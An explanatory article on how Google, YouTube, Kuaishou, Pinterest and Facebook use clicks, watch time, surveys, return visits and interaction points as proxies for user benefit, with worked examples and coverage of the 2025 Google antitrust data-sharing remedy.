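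The evidence is mixed on how well RankEmbed handles rare queries, where generalising should help most. According to Nayak's notes, it does very well on common queries but can perform poorly on rare ones. An article in the trade publication PPC Land, *Google's RankEmbed system forced to share secrets in antitrust remedy*, calls it effective on rare queries. Both could be right if RankEmbed handled rare queries better than Google's earlier systems did, but still not as well as it handled common ones.

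### The "almost right thing"

In January 2016 Lehman prepared a set of slides arguing that Google should unify its many separate systems for predicting clicks. In the slides, *Unified Click Prediction* (Lehman, 2016), he begins by explaining why clicks should not be the final goal. Ranking purely by what people want to click would cause four kinds of harm:

- It would promote low-quality clickbait.
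- It would promote results that are genuinely appealing but irrelevant to the query.
- It would be "too forgiving of optionalization", which seems to mean ignoring some of the words in the query.
- It would push official pages down and pornography up.

Correcting perfectly for position would still leave most of these harms. In his notes, Lehman compares ranking by clicks to cheating at school by memorising the material without understanding it. He also mentions anxieties about "grandfathering" and "discoverability", presumably meaning that old pages keep their rankings and new ones are hard to find.

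Despite all this, Lehman recommends predicting clicks. He argues that what people want to click is close to what Google wants to show, and that Google has so many examples that it can do this "almost right thing" extremely well. The strategy is to predict which results people will click, boost those results, and patch up the resulting problems with quality and relevance. He adds that Google had already done this for years.

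Training on clicks appeals to engineers because it makes success easy to measure. Google was collecting about a billion new examples of user behaviour a day, so a team could train a model on past clicks and see within a day or so whether it predicted the next ones better. There is no comparable test for search quality. The people predicting clicks could leave balancing different measures, and anything hard to quantify, to later stages of the system, which involved human evaluation.

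This division of labour is sensible if the later stages catch the errors, but someone at Google has to notice a failure before writing a patch for it. In the first section's example, page A is less helpful than page B but gets more clicks. The click team's test would not reveal that failure, because ranking A first counts as a success.

The slides are a proposal, and the public copy is abridged. They are good evidence of how an engineer close to the work saw the problem in 2016, but weaker evidence of what Google built afterwards.

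### A million ratings and 100 billion clicks

Lehman argued for clicks largely because Google had so many of them: roughly 100 billion, compared with about a million human ratings. He wrote that a million ratings are more than enough to tune the curves that turn a signal into a score, but give only a coarse picture of how people use search results.

His example is the abbreviation "dvm", for Doctor of Veterinary Medicine. Click data showed that Google was ranking pages with "dvm" in the title too low for queries that began with "dr". A person searching for "dr" and a surname may well want a vet, but an engineer is unlikely to think of writing a rule for this. A set of about 15,000 rating examples contained only a couple of relevant cases, while the click data contained about a million, roughly as many as all of Google's human ratings combined.

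If the true click-through rate is 10 per cent, an estimate from two impressions has a standard error of about 21 percentage points, which makes it useless. With a million impressions the error is 0.03 points, and a model can learn even a slight preference for vets. But that much data also measures the appeal of a misleading title just as precisely. In the "dvm" case people probably did want the vet, but confirming that takes evidence other than clicks.

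Raters can supply this evidence. Google's *Logging & Ranking*, a presentation from May 2020, explains how the company turns clicks, scrolls and pauses into guesses about which results were good. Engineers start with a small set of results that raters or other trusted sources have judged. They look at how users behaved with the good and bad results, then apply those patterns to the rest of the log. This is similar to how Fox and colleagues compared behaviour with satisfaction ratings, except that a rater is usually not the person who searched.

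The speaker admits that the patterns are only statistical. If someone clicks on three results, for example, the most likely explanation is that all three were bad because the query was hard, yet a system that counted each click as a success would record three successes.

Page design can make it harder to guess what a click means. In a 2017 Google presentation, Lehman argued that when a page shows ten plain links, users read the titles and snippets and click the result they think is best. Once a page also has cards that open, expand or scroll, a tap may mean several things. He testified that he gave the talk because he worried that busier pages were making clicks harder to interpret and that the designers did not realise how much ranking depended on clicks.

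Google also uses ratings directly. According to the 2023 slides, RankBrain and DeepRank, two of its other ranking models, get a final round of training on them. For most simpler signals, engineers fit a curve to page content, clicks and rater labels, then set the thresholds by hand, according to notes the US Department of Justice published from another call with a Google engineer. This lets them inspect a signal and adjust it when it starts to boost the wrong pages.

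Ratings also have weaknesses. Raters must guess what the searcher wanted, and their grades may depend on how the results look. According to one slide in the 2023 deck, Google's practice of judging results in a mobile layout understated Bing's quality. That argument was made in litigation, and much of the evidence for it is redacted, but it is a reasonable warning against treating a rater's score as an accurate measure of user benefit.

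### Does Google avoid predicting clicks?

On the 2025 call, Nayak said that Google avoids simply "predicting clicks" because clicks are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better user experience. This seems to directly contradict Lehman's slides, in which he recommended predicting clicks and said that Google had been doing so for years.

Lehman's and Nayak's accounts conflict less than they seem to, and much of the difference depends on the word "simply". Lehman also rejected a ranking based on clicks alone, which is why his strategy ends with patches. Nayak can't have meant that Google keeps clicks out of ranking, because the same notes describe Navboost as a count of clicks. Both accounts fit a system that learns heavily from clicks and then corrects the results with ratings and other signals.

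Lehman called clicks close to the goal, while Nayak called them a poor proxy. Their circumstances explain some of this disagreement. Lehman was trying to win colleagues over to a large project on click prediction, so he had reason to stress how much clicks could do. Nayak was speaking with Google's lawyers while the plaintiffs wanted the company to hand over click data, and the plaintiffs' case would be weaker if that data seemed less important. Nayak also raised the problem of manipulation. Lehman's four harms all come from honest users clicking on what appeals to them, but a company can also corrupt the log directly by paying people or using programs to click on its own pages.

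Google's technology had also changed in the nine years between the slides and the call. Lehman testified that in 2016 computers could barely read a web page, so Google had people read pages and watched how they reacted, which he called reading by proxy. He had expected machines to need user data to learn to understand language, and was surprised when large models learned it from text alone. BERT, a language model that Google developed around 2018, beat all of the company's earlier systems combined at finding short answers to show above the search results.

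A model that can interpret a page's text has less need for clicks to determine what the page is about. According to Nayak's notes, Google's newer models use less and less data, though the company's general rule is to keep using more data as long as it improves the product. Clicks could remain useful even if they are no longer needed to determine a page's topic, because a better understanding of the text doesn't show which of two relevant pages people prefer.

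### The order to share click data

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, chiefly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make it the default. In his remedies opinion of September 2025, *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), he found that these deals had also deprived rivals of user data. Google uses such data at every stage of search, from deciding which pages to collect to ranking them. More searches produced more data, which improved the results and attracted more searches.

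The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued on 5 December, orders Google to give approved competitors, including AI companies that answer questions, the user data behind RankEmbed and behind Glue, a statistical model. Glue's log covers 13 months and includes clicks, hovers and everything that appeared on the results page. Google must provide the data at marginal cost at least twice, and the court will decide exactly how often. Google does not have to hand over its algorithms or ranking signals.

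Competitors may use the data only for search, search advertising or AI products of this kind, and they can't sell or share it without permission. Mehta warns in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which explains the judgment, that the data is likely to contain highly sensitive information about individuals even after privacy safeguards are applied. The plaintiffs and a technical committee must first decide on those safeguards, and Google then has up to six months to implement them.

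The safeguards could remove much of the data that rivals lack. One common method, k-anonymity, releases a record only if at least k people share it, so it filters out rare queries. Tech Policy Press' *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay* quotes the September opinion on an earlier data release in Europe, where Google's privacy filters excluded 99 per cent of queries. The excluded queries may account for a much smaller share of all searches, because common queries repeat so often. But a smaller search engine probably already has some clicks on common queries, and it most needs data on the rare ones.

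Rivals may also get the clicks without the ratings that help Google interpret them. The September opinion, as quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, defines user-side data as what Google collects when it pairs a query with a response, such as clicks and how quickly people return from a page. Scores from human raters do not seem to fit that definition. If they are excluded, a competitor will have to pay for its own ratings or risk training its search engine to favor clickbait as well as useful pages. It can still correct for the effect of position on clicks, because the Glue data includes the order in which results appeared.

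Google argues that sharing would do it irreparable harm. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes an affidavit from Elizabeth Reid, Google's head of search, who says that competitors would profit from its work and that a leak could expose users' queries and locations. The privacy risk is real, as the judge also recognised, but Reid's estimate of the harm to Google comes from a party to the case.

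Google appealed on 16 January 2026, and the Justice Department and states filed their own appeal on 3 February (Bloomberg Law, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In May, Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing requirements during the appeal because any sharing was still months away, but he left Google free to ask again (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). In its final brief in October, Google attacked both the finding of monopoly and the order to share data (Koenig, *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win*, 2026). By 23 November, the appeals court had scheduled oral argument for January 2027 (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

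## YouTube: from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has changed the goal of its recommendations twice. In 2012 it switched from favouring the videos people were most likely to click to favouring those they would keep watching. It later added satisfaction surveys, because people sometimes watch for a long time and regret it. Both changes fixed a real fault, but watch time can favour slow videos, and so few people answer the surveys that a model has to predict nearly all the answers.

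### Why YouTube moved away from clicks

When the engineer Cristos Goodrow took over YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, his team prioritised views above everything else and trained the system to maximise clicks. Views rose sharply, but Goodrow explains in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* that people were hopping from one video to the next. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a thumbnail showing a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. If that person then tried two more videos, the system counted all three views as successes. A better recommendation would have ended the search after one click, but it would have produced fewer views.

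On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it recommended. Views fell by about 20 per cent in a day, but Goodrow says that just as many people kept visiting and that watch time rose. By May, average watch time was four minutes, up from one minute a year earlier, though other changes during that year may have contributed. Some creators phoned to say that YouTube must be broken, including one who had quit his job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading. YouTube made the same change to search in October and described the early results as "less clicking, more watching".

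In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post for creators from August 2012, YouTube argued that people who watch more are probably happier with what they have found, and that they also create more opportunities for revenue. Goodrow also told Business Insider that longer viewing means more adverts. Both reasons count against a misleading video that people abandon after ten seconds. But they conflict when someone keeps watching a video that does them little good, and YouTube couldn't tell how often that happened because its evidence at the time consisted of viewing figures.

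### Predicting minutes with a yes-or-no model

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes the system YouTube built on this idea. The system estimates how many minutes of viewing each impression will bring, using logistic regression, a method that normally predicts a yes or a no. It weights each click by the number of minutes the person then watched and gives each impression without a click a weight of 1.

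Take N impressions that look identical to the model, of which k led to a click, and let Tᵢ be the minutes watched after click i. The cross-entropy loss from the first section becomes

loss = −[ Σ Tᵢ · log p + (N − k) · log(1 − p) ]

This is smallest when

p / (1 − p) = Σ Tᵢ / (N − k)

The left side is the odds of a click, in the sense in which a bookmaker uses the word, except that the weights have inflated them. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) shows what they now measure. Dividing the top and bottom of the right side by N gives

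odds = E(T) / (1 − CTR)

where E(T) is the average number of minutes watched per impression, counting zero for impressions without a click. If the click-through rate is around 1 per cent, the odds overstate the expected watch time by only about 1 per cent, so the system can use them as a forecast of minutes.

Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Video A | Video B |
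|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 100 | 40 |
| Minutes watched per click | 1 | 6 |
| Total minutes | 100 | 240 |
| Odds | 100/900 = 0.11 | 240/960 = 0.25 |
| Actual minutes per impression | 0.10 | 0.24 |

A model trained on clicks ranks A first because its click-through rate is 10 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for B. With the new weights, B scores more than twice as high as A. If A is the video of the man in his living room and B is the video of the fight, the change has done what YouTube wanted.

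The approximation slightly favours videos that get more clicks. If A's viewers stayed for 2.3 minutes each, A would produce 230 minutes of viewing, fewer than B's 240, but its odds would be 230/900, or about 0.256, and it would still rank first. The effect matters in this example because the click-through rates are high, but it almost disappears at rates near 1 per cent.

### The padded tutorial

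The same rule can easily favour the worse of two useful videos. Two tutorials on how to stop a tap dripping might each get 50 clicks from 1,000 impressions. One lasts two minutes, and everyone watches it to the end and fixes the tap. The other lasts 12 minutes and gives the same instructions, but only after a greeting, a sponsor's message and some anecdotes. Its viewers get what they need after eight minutes and leave.

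The short tutorial gets 100 minutes of viewing and odds of 100/950, or 0.11, while the padded one gets 400 minutes and odds of 0.42. The short video would need about 174 clicks instead of 50 to match that. Everyone's tap gets fixed either way, but the padded video takes an extra 300 minutes of its 50 viewers' time in total, and those minutes raise its odds.

YouTube told creators in 2012 that making videos longer would not necessarily help, because a long video has more chances to lose its audience. This is true of a comedy sketch that drags on, and it would be true of the tutorial if viewers gave up after 90 seconds on average, since its odds would then be only 75/950, or 0.08. So watch time penalises padding that drives viewers away, but rewards padding they put up with because they need what comes after it.

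YouTube also said it was counting the videos people watched next, which could help the short tutorial if viewers spent the time they saved on other videos. But someone with a dripping tap will probably close the app and start the repair.

Part of the problem is that the weights treat eight minutes as four times as valuable as two. *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025) criticises this assumption, since interest may not grow in proportion to time. As a remedy, it describes grouping videos by length and predicting how a person's watch time will compare with that of other viewers in the same group. A two-minute video that people finish can then score near the top of its group, while the padded tutorial has to compete with other 12-minute videos. This removes much of the advantage of length, but not all the noise. *Uncovering User Interest from Biased and Noised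 Watch Time in Video Recommendation* (2023) treats the two as separate faults, because people also watch videos that turn out not to interest them. Whatever the group, finishing a video also doesn't show whether the viewer managed to fix the dripping tap.

### Asking viewers and guessing the rest

In a later post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube conceded that "not all watchtime is equal". Its example was staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. The company now asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that YouTube had shifted its recommendations towards satisfaction in 2016, as measured by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. But Fortune's unnamed sources said YouTube was also tracking total time on the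 site, and that this affected search results, advertising and payments to creators.

Few viewers answer the surveys, so YouTube trains a model to predict how the others would have answered. The input is information about the viewer, the video and the situation, and the label is the number of stars the viewer gave. The model can then predict a rating for any viewer and video. YouTube tests the model by comparing its predictions with survey answers kept out of the training data.

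*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a YouTube ranking model that predicts both engagement and satisfaction. For each of a few hundred candidate videos, it estimates clicks and time spent as measures of engagement, and likes, dismissals and ratings as measures of satisfaction. The model is trained with cross-entropy loss for yes-or-no actions such as likes, and with the squared difference between predicted and actual values for quantities such as time spent or star ratings.

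Training one network on all these tasks can make its predictions worse when the tasks have little in common, because an adjustment that improves click predictions may harm rating predictions. YouTube's engineers therefore gave the model several small networks, called experts, and a separate gate for each task that sets how much each expert contributes. This lets the tasks share what is useful to both and otherwise rely on different experts. Another small network corrects for position bias, much like the two-tower model in the Baidu tests.

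The predictions then have to become one score. Instead of adding them, as LinkedIn does, the 2019 paper combines them by what it calls weighted multiplication, with weights that engineers tune by hand. The usual form of such a score is

score = Π (predictionᵢ)^wᵢ

Suppose the model predicts eight minutes of viewing and a 0.2 chance of four or five stars for the padded tutorial, and two minutes and a 0.9 chance for the short one. If both weights are 1, the padded tutorial scores 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the short one scores 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the short one ranks higher. If the weight on satisfaction drops to 0.5, the scores are about 3.6 and 1.9, and the padded one ranks higher. The order changes at a weight of about 0.92. The 0.2 and 0.9 are based on the surveys, but YouTube's engineers had to choose the weights, and they chose ones that did well on both engagement and satisfaction.

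Non-response is the most serious weakness of these predictions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 viewers were satisfied with a video and 400 were not, and that 1 per cent of the satisfied viewers and 3 per cent of the dissatisfied ones answer the survey. YouTube would receive six good ratings and 12 bad ones, and would conclude that a third of viewers were satisfied when the true figure is 60 per cent. Testing the model on survey answers held out of its training would not expose the error, because those answers also come from people who were willing to respond, and a model could predict them perfectly while being wrong about everyone else.

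Engineers can weight each answer by the inverse of the person's chance of responding, just as Joachims and colleagues weighted clicks. In the example, this turns six answers into 600 and 12 into 400, the correct totals. A search engine can find its weights by experiment, but a survey team can't observe how satisfied the viewers who didn't respond were, so it has to assume that they resemble respondents with similar histories.

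Even a perfect survey would measure only satisfaction, and YouTube points out that someone may be delighted with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore has human evaluators judge quality, trains models on their judgments, and demotes videos that come close to breaking its rules. Demoting videos need not reduce engagement. In a post defending its recommendations, YouTube reported that watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, compared with setting no limits.

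### A model of the viewer who keeps scrolling

Viewers of the padded tutorial have to wait for what they want, while someone who stays up too late watching videos wants to stop but doesn't. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model the second problem to find out whether a platform whose only goal is its users' happiness could achieve it by maximising engagement.

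In the model, a person has an impulsive side and a considered side, and only the considered side's preferences count as the person's benefit. The platform offers a stream of items, such as short videos. After each one, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the "moreishness" of the content, as with crisps. If it does, the person carries on without thinking. Otherwise, the considered side decides whether to stay.

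While the considered side is still interested, it gains an average of v̄ from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. It also decides whether to open the app, knowing how a typical session will go.

A session therefore has an expected 1/(1 − q) items that the considered side wants, followed by p/(1 − p) that it doesn't want but sits through anyway. In the first part each item is worth v̄ − W to the person, and in the second part each one costs W. Adding up the two parts gives

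session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the person stays away and both are zero. The results below use v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8.

| Moreishness p | Expected items per session | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, sessions get longer and the person benefits less from them. Engagement peaks at ten items, the point at which the visit is no longer worth anything to the person. If p rises slightly further, the person quits. This seems sudden to the platform because every earlier measurement was improving.

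Suppose the platform instead leaves p at 0 and makes its content interesting for longer, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9. Sessions again grow from five items to ten, but this time utility rises from 5 to 10. An experiment that measured only session length would give the same result in both cases. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a platform needs other evidence about its content or its users to tell whether longer sessions benefit users.

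Moreishness isn't always harmful in the model, because compelling videos can also be better ones. If v̄ in the example rises by 0.8 for every unit of p, then utility is 6 at p = 0.5, compared with 5 with no impulse. Beyond that point utility falls, while sessions keep growing to nearly 14 items, where utility is again zero. Banning everything moreish or maximising engagement would therefore leave this person worse off than at p = 0.5.

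The model makes the strong assumptions that items don't change in quality during a session and that the platform doesn't adjust to what the person has just watched. It also assumes that the considered side correctly predicts its own lapses, though many people fail to predict how long they will stay on an app. The model leaves out addiction in the stricter sense, where past use changes how much a person enjoys or needs further use. It treats the considered side's preferences as the person's true ones, although people can judge themselves too harshly for spending an evening on silly videos. Kleinberg and colleagues didn't fit the model to data, so it shows that longer sessions can make people worse off but not how often they do.

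### Tastes the system never learns about

Even when users choose sensibly, engagement can mislead if the platform doesn't offer what they would like best. Besbes and colleagues analyse this case in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024). In their model, most users prefer popular content and a minority prefer niche content, but the platform doesn't know at first which users are which. At each visit, users compare the items on offer and either take the best one or leave. The platform learns their tastes from these choices.

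Some invented numbers show how this goes wrong. Of 100 new users, 80 get a value of 1 from a popular video and don't want a niche one. The other 20 get 0.3 from the popular video but would get 2 from the niche one. Doing something else is worth 0.2 to everyone, so those 20 will watch a popular video if nothing better is offered. If the platform recommends two popular videos, all 100 users watch one, and the total value is 80 + 6 = 86. If it recommends one of each kind, engagement is still 100 views, but the total value is 80 + 40 = 120.

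The second list also lets the platform learn which 20 people chose the niche video and serve them better next time. With the first list it never finds out, and its log shows 20 apparently contented viewers of popular videos. Google has the same problem with good pages it has never shown. In Besbes and colleagues' model, maximising engagement can lose a lot of utility, but a platform that starts with a mix and cares enough about the future can get close to the best possible result on both engagement and utility. The mix loses little engagement because anyone who dislikes the niche item can pick the popular one beside it.

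That low-risk way of learning depends on showing several items at once. An app that plays one full-screen video at a time would have to risk boring someone to find out whether they like niche content. The model also assumes that people choose what is best for them, which Kleinberg and colleagues doubt, so a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

### Training directly on questionnaires

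*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most direct tests of surveys as a training signal. The researchers, nearly all from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, put a small question at the bottom of the screen during playback: "Are you satisfied with this video?" Viewers could tap satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appeared only after a viewer had watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point.

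The satisfaction survey appeared on about 0.5 per cent of views, and fewer than 2 per cent of those shown it responded. A million views produced about 5,000 surveys and fewer than 100 responses. If the engineers had simply added these responses to the ordinary training data, they would have had little effect because the clicks and watch times were far more numerous.

Their solution was to give the answers a part of the model to themselves. A small set of extra parameters learns only from questionnaires, and the rest of the model can read its output but can't overwrite it. This part learns from pairs of videos, one that drew a better answer than the other, with the loss

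loss = −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the better and worse video, and σ turns their difference into a probability. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the better video scores 2 higher, the loss is 0.13. A further loss, adapted from a method for training language models on human preferences, trains the main ranking model to favor the better video too. This is the only model whose score determines what people see.

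Li and colleagues tested the system against Kuaishou's existing ranker for seven days in two parts of the service, using 5.1 per cent of traffic.

| Change against the existing ranker | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| Dissatisfied answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos viewed | +0.63% | +0.84% |
| Videos forwarded to others | +2.18% | +2.05% |
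| Seven-day retention measure | +0.04% | +0.04% |

The changes are small, as is usual on a mature platform, but satisfaction and engagement both rose, as they did in Meta's survey test on Reels. A company can apparently give surveys some influence without losing viewing time. It is less clear from these results what would happen if the company weighted satisfaction heavily enough to reduce viewing time.

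The test also used the same questionnaire to train and evaluate the system. If certain kinds of people are more likely to answer, the new ranker may have learned to please those people, and the satisfaction figures would still improve. Because of its timing, the questionnaire misses anyone who swiped away within a few seconds, and the remaining viewers rate the video while it is still playing. Ratings of individual videos also miss regret about the whole session, since someone can be satisfied with each of 80 videos and wish the next morning that they had gone to bed.

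Li and colleagues checked whether the survey answers were meaningful by comparing them with behaviour. People who said they were dissatisfied had engaged with that video less than they usually did, and satisfied people had engaged more, which suggests that viewers weren't tapping at random. But the answers are most useful when they disagree with behaviour, because otherwise there would be no need to ask. A comparison of averages can't show how common those disagreements are.

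### Return visits as a target

Some platforms instead measure whether people come back. Almost every user supplies this signal without answering a survey, and in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's deliberate side decides whether to visit. The drawback is that a return comes hours or weeks later, and any one recommendation can have contributed only a little to it.

Pinterest, a site where people browse and save images, has therefore looked for earlier behaviour that predicts whether people will return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had used the site on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4 per cent of them later used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers trained a model on hundreds of thousands of examples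 to identify this group from a single day's activity. Given one person who became more active and one who did not, the model ranked the first higher between 65 and 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

At first, clicking on Pins seemed to predict lasting use, but people who see more Pins also click more. When the researchers divided clicks by impressions and compared each person with their own recent average, more clicking went with a lower chance of becoming a regular user. Raw counts can therefore mislead teams choosing training signals. Saves and deep exploration of related Pins remained good signs under both calculations.

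Wang and colleagues used these findings to design what they call downstream rewards. One gives a Pin credit for what people do later in the session, with less credit for later steps. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and a person saves something at the first and third steps after opening a Pin, the Pin's reward is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. In tests lasting three to four weeks, a version based on downloads and screenshots raised "successful sessions" by 0.36 per cent. Pinterest also reports that this kind of reward increased weekly users by 0.1 per cent.

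Another reward is negative, and applies when someone opens a Pin, closes it almost at once and does nothing further with it, which the system treats as a sign of a poor recommendation. Pinterest first set the limit at one second for everybody. The overall figures for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed that less committed users were becoming less active and returning less. They often took an interest in a Pin after only half a second, so the penalty had applied to some recommendations they liked. With a limit of half a second for them and one second for core users, successful sessions rose by 0.16 per cent over a month, total time rose by 0.35 per cent, and people hid or reported fewer Pins. The average from the first launch had hidden harm to a minority, much as total engagement does in the model by Besbes and colleagues.

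A third reward addresses narrow recommendations more directly by doubling the training weight of a Pin if the person engaged with it and it was unlike all their known interests. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest rose by 0.18 per cent, and saves on the home feed rose by 0.42 per cent.

All of these rewards are still based on logged behaviour. Pinterest counts a session as successful if the person saves, searches, opens a Pin or takes one of several other actions at least once, which doesn't measure whether the visit was worthwhile. The case for the rewards also rests partly on the finding that people with longer sessions return sooner. The median return came about 2.7 hours earlier after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a correlation. A person with a free week or a strong habit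 would have long sessions and return quickly whatever Pinterest recommended.

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to separate habit and impulse from benefit by looking at when people return. They object that in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues people either visit or stay away, whereas real users come more or less often. In their own model each session raises the chance of another visit in two ways. An impulsive pull is strong but fades fast, while the pull of having gained something lasts longer. The rate of visits at time t is

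λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)) ]

The sum runs over past sessions at times t′, and μ is the rate at which the person would visit anyway. α₁ and α₂ are the expected numbers of extra visits a session triggers through impulse and through benefit, and β₁ and β₂ are the rates at which these two effects fade. The impulse effect fades faster, so β₁ is larger than β₂.

Suppose α₁ and α₂ are both 0.4, and the effects fade at rates of 2 and 0.1 per day. One day after a session, impulse adds 0.11 visits a day and benefit adds 0.04. After a week, impulse adds almost nothing, while benefit still adds 0.02. So if people who watched cookery videos are still returning more often a week later, the model attributes that to benefit. The platform can then rank videos by their estimated lasting effect. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, enough data will separate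 the two effects. In simulations, ranking by the lasting effect gave users far more utility than ranking by engagement.

The simulated users behaved according to the model, but real users may not. Agarwal and colleagues say they leave out long-term addiction. Someone who has opened the same app on the bus every morning for three years has a lasting reason to return, which the model would tend to count as benefit. When Pinterest added its rewards to the model that ranks notifications, weekly users rose by about 0.11 per cent, but a well-chosen notification can also bring a person back whether or not the last visit did them any good.

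Experiments in which people give up a platform are a better guide to how much habit matters. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies in which people induced to stop using social media did not appear less happy, and some appeared happier. Many had presumably been returning every day until then, so return visits can overstate how much people benefit. They can also understate it, since someone who has fixed a dripping tap has no reason to come back for another plumbing video.

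## Facebook: the 2018 change that weighted comments and reactions

In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts likely to start conversations between friends, even though it expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Comments take some effort and connect people, which makes them look like better evidence of benefit than YouTube's minutes of viewing, but people also comment to argue. Publishers and political parties told Facebook that they were posting more divisive material to get those comments. Internal documents made public in 2021 support some parts of this account strongly and others weakly.

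### Time away after a click

By 2014, Facebook knew that clicks could mislead. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) announced a measure against clickbait, meaning links whose headlines urge people to click but reveal little about the article. These links got many clicks, so Facebook showed them to more people. Yet in a company survey, people preferred, 80 per cent of the time, headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article.

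Facebook made two corrections. It began to measure a form of dwell time by checking whether people who clicked a link stayed away for a while or came straight back. It also compared the number of clicks with the number of likes, comments and shares.

Digiday objected that judging links by how long readers spent away from Facebook might also hurt publishers who deliver news efficiently, since quick answers produce short dwell times. Two years later, Facebook started predicting how long each person would spend reading an article in its own mobile browser (Fortune, 2016). This measured reading more directly but didn't solve the problem for efficient publishers. The other correction, which treated discussion as a sign that a click had been worthwhile, was closer to Facebook's 2018 change.

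### Points for interactions

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, said Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show them higher in the feed. He warned publishers and businesses that posts without reactions or comments could lose the most reach, and promised to keep demoting "engagement bait", posts that goad people into commenting. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

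Facebook had another reason for the change, which it publicised less. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, that people were posting less of their own material, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. The Journal's evidence came from documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied and later provided to Congress.

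Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and put the first version together in just over a month. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article based on the same documents, gives the points for early 2018:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad or angry) | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
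| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

"Significant" meant roughly five or more different words or, for messages and reshares, a photo or video. According to the Journal, some event replies earned 30 points. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people were connected only through a shared group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

To set the points, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Facebook also ran experiments in which some people got a few extra likes or comments on their posts, and used the results to predict how much more people would post after getting such feedback. The 30 points for a comment therefore partly reflect how well comments encourage people to keep posting, which is a poor measure of what readers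 gain from the discussion.

An invented example shows how the points work when a person's friends see two posts 1,000 times each.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Holiday photo | Divisive article |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 150 | 40 |
| Love reactions | 20 | 0 |
| Angry reactions | 0 | 30 |
| Significant comments | 5 | 20 |
| Total points | 400 | 790 |

The article gets almost twice as many points as the photo because a long comment earns the same points whether it insults or congratulates someone. Setting the angry reaction's weight to zero would cut the article's total to 640, which is still well ahead of the photo's. The photo would then win only if a comment were worth less than 14 points. The lower multiplier for strangers makes no difference here because the people arguing are friends.

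Even Facebook friendship may be a weak sign of closeness. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee argued that ranking had left almost no downside to accepting friend requests, since Facebook would hide posts from any dull friends. If so, giving full points to interactions between friends would often reward exchanges between people who barely know each other.

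### How the weights changed

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, a Washington Post article by Merrill and Oremus (2021), reports that in 2017 Facebook began giving each of the five emoji reactions five times the weight of a like. Facebook reasoned that choosing a reaction took more effort than a like and showed a stronger response. It cut the weight to four in 2018 and to 1.5 in 2020. That September, it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two.

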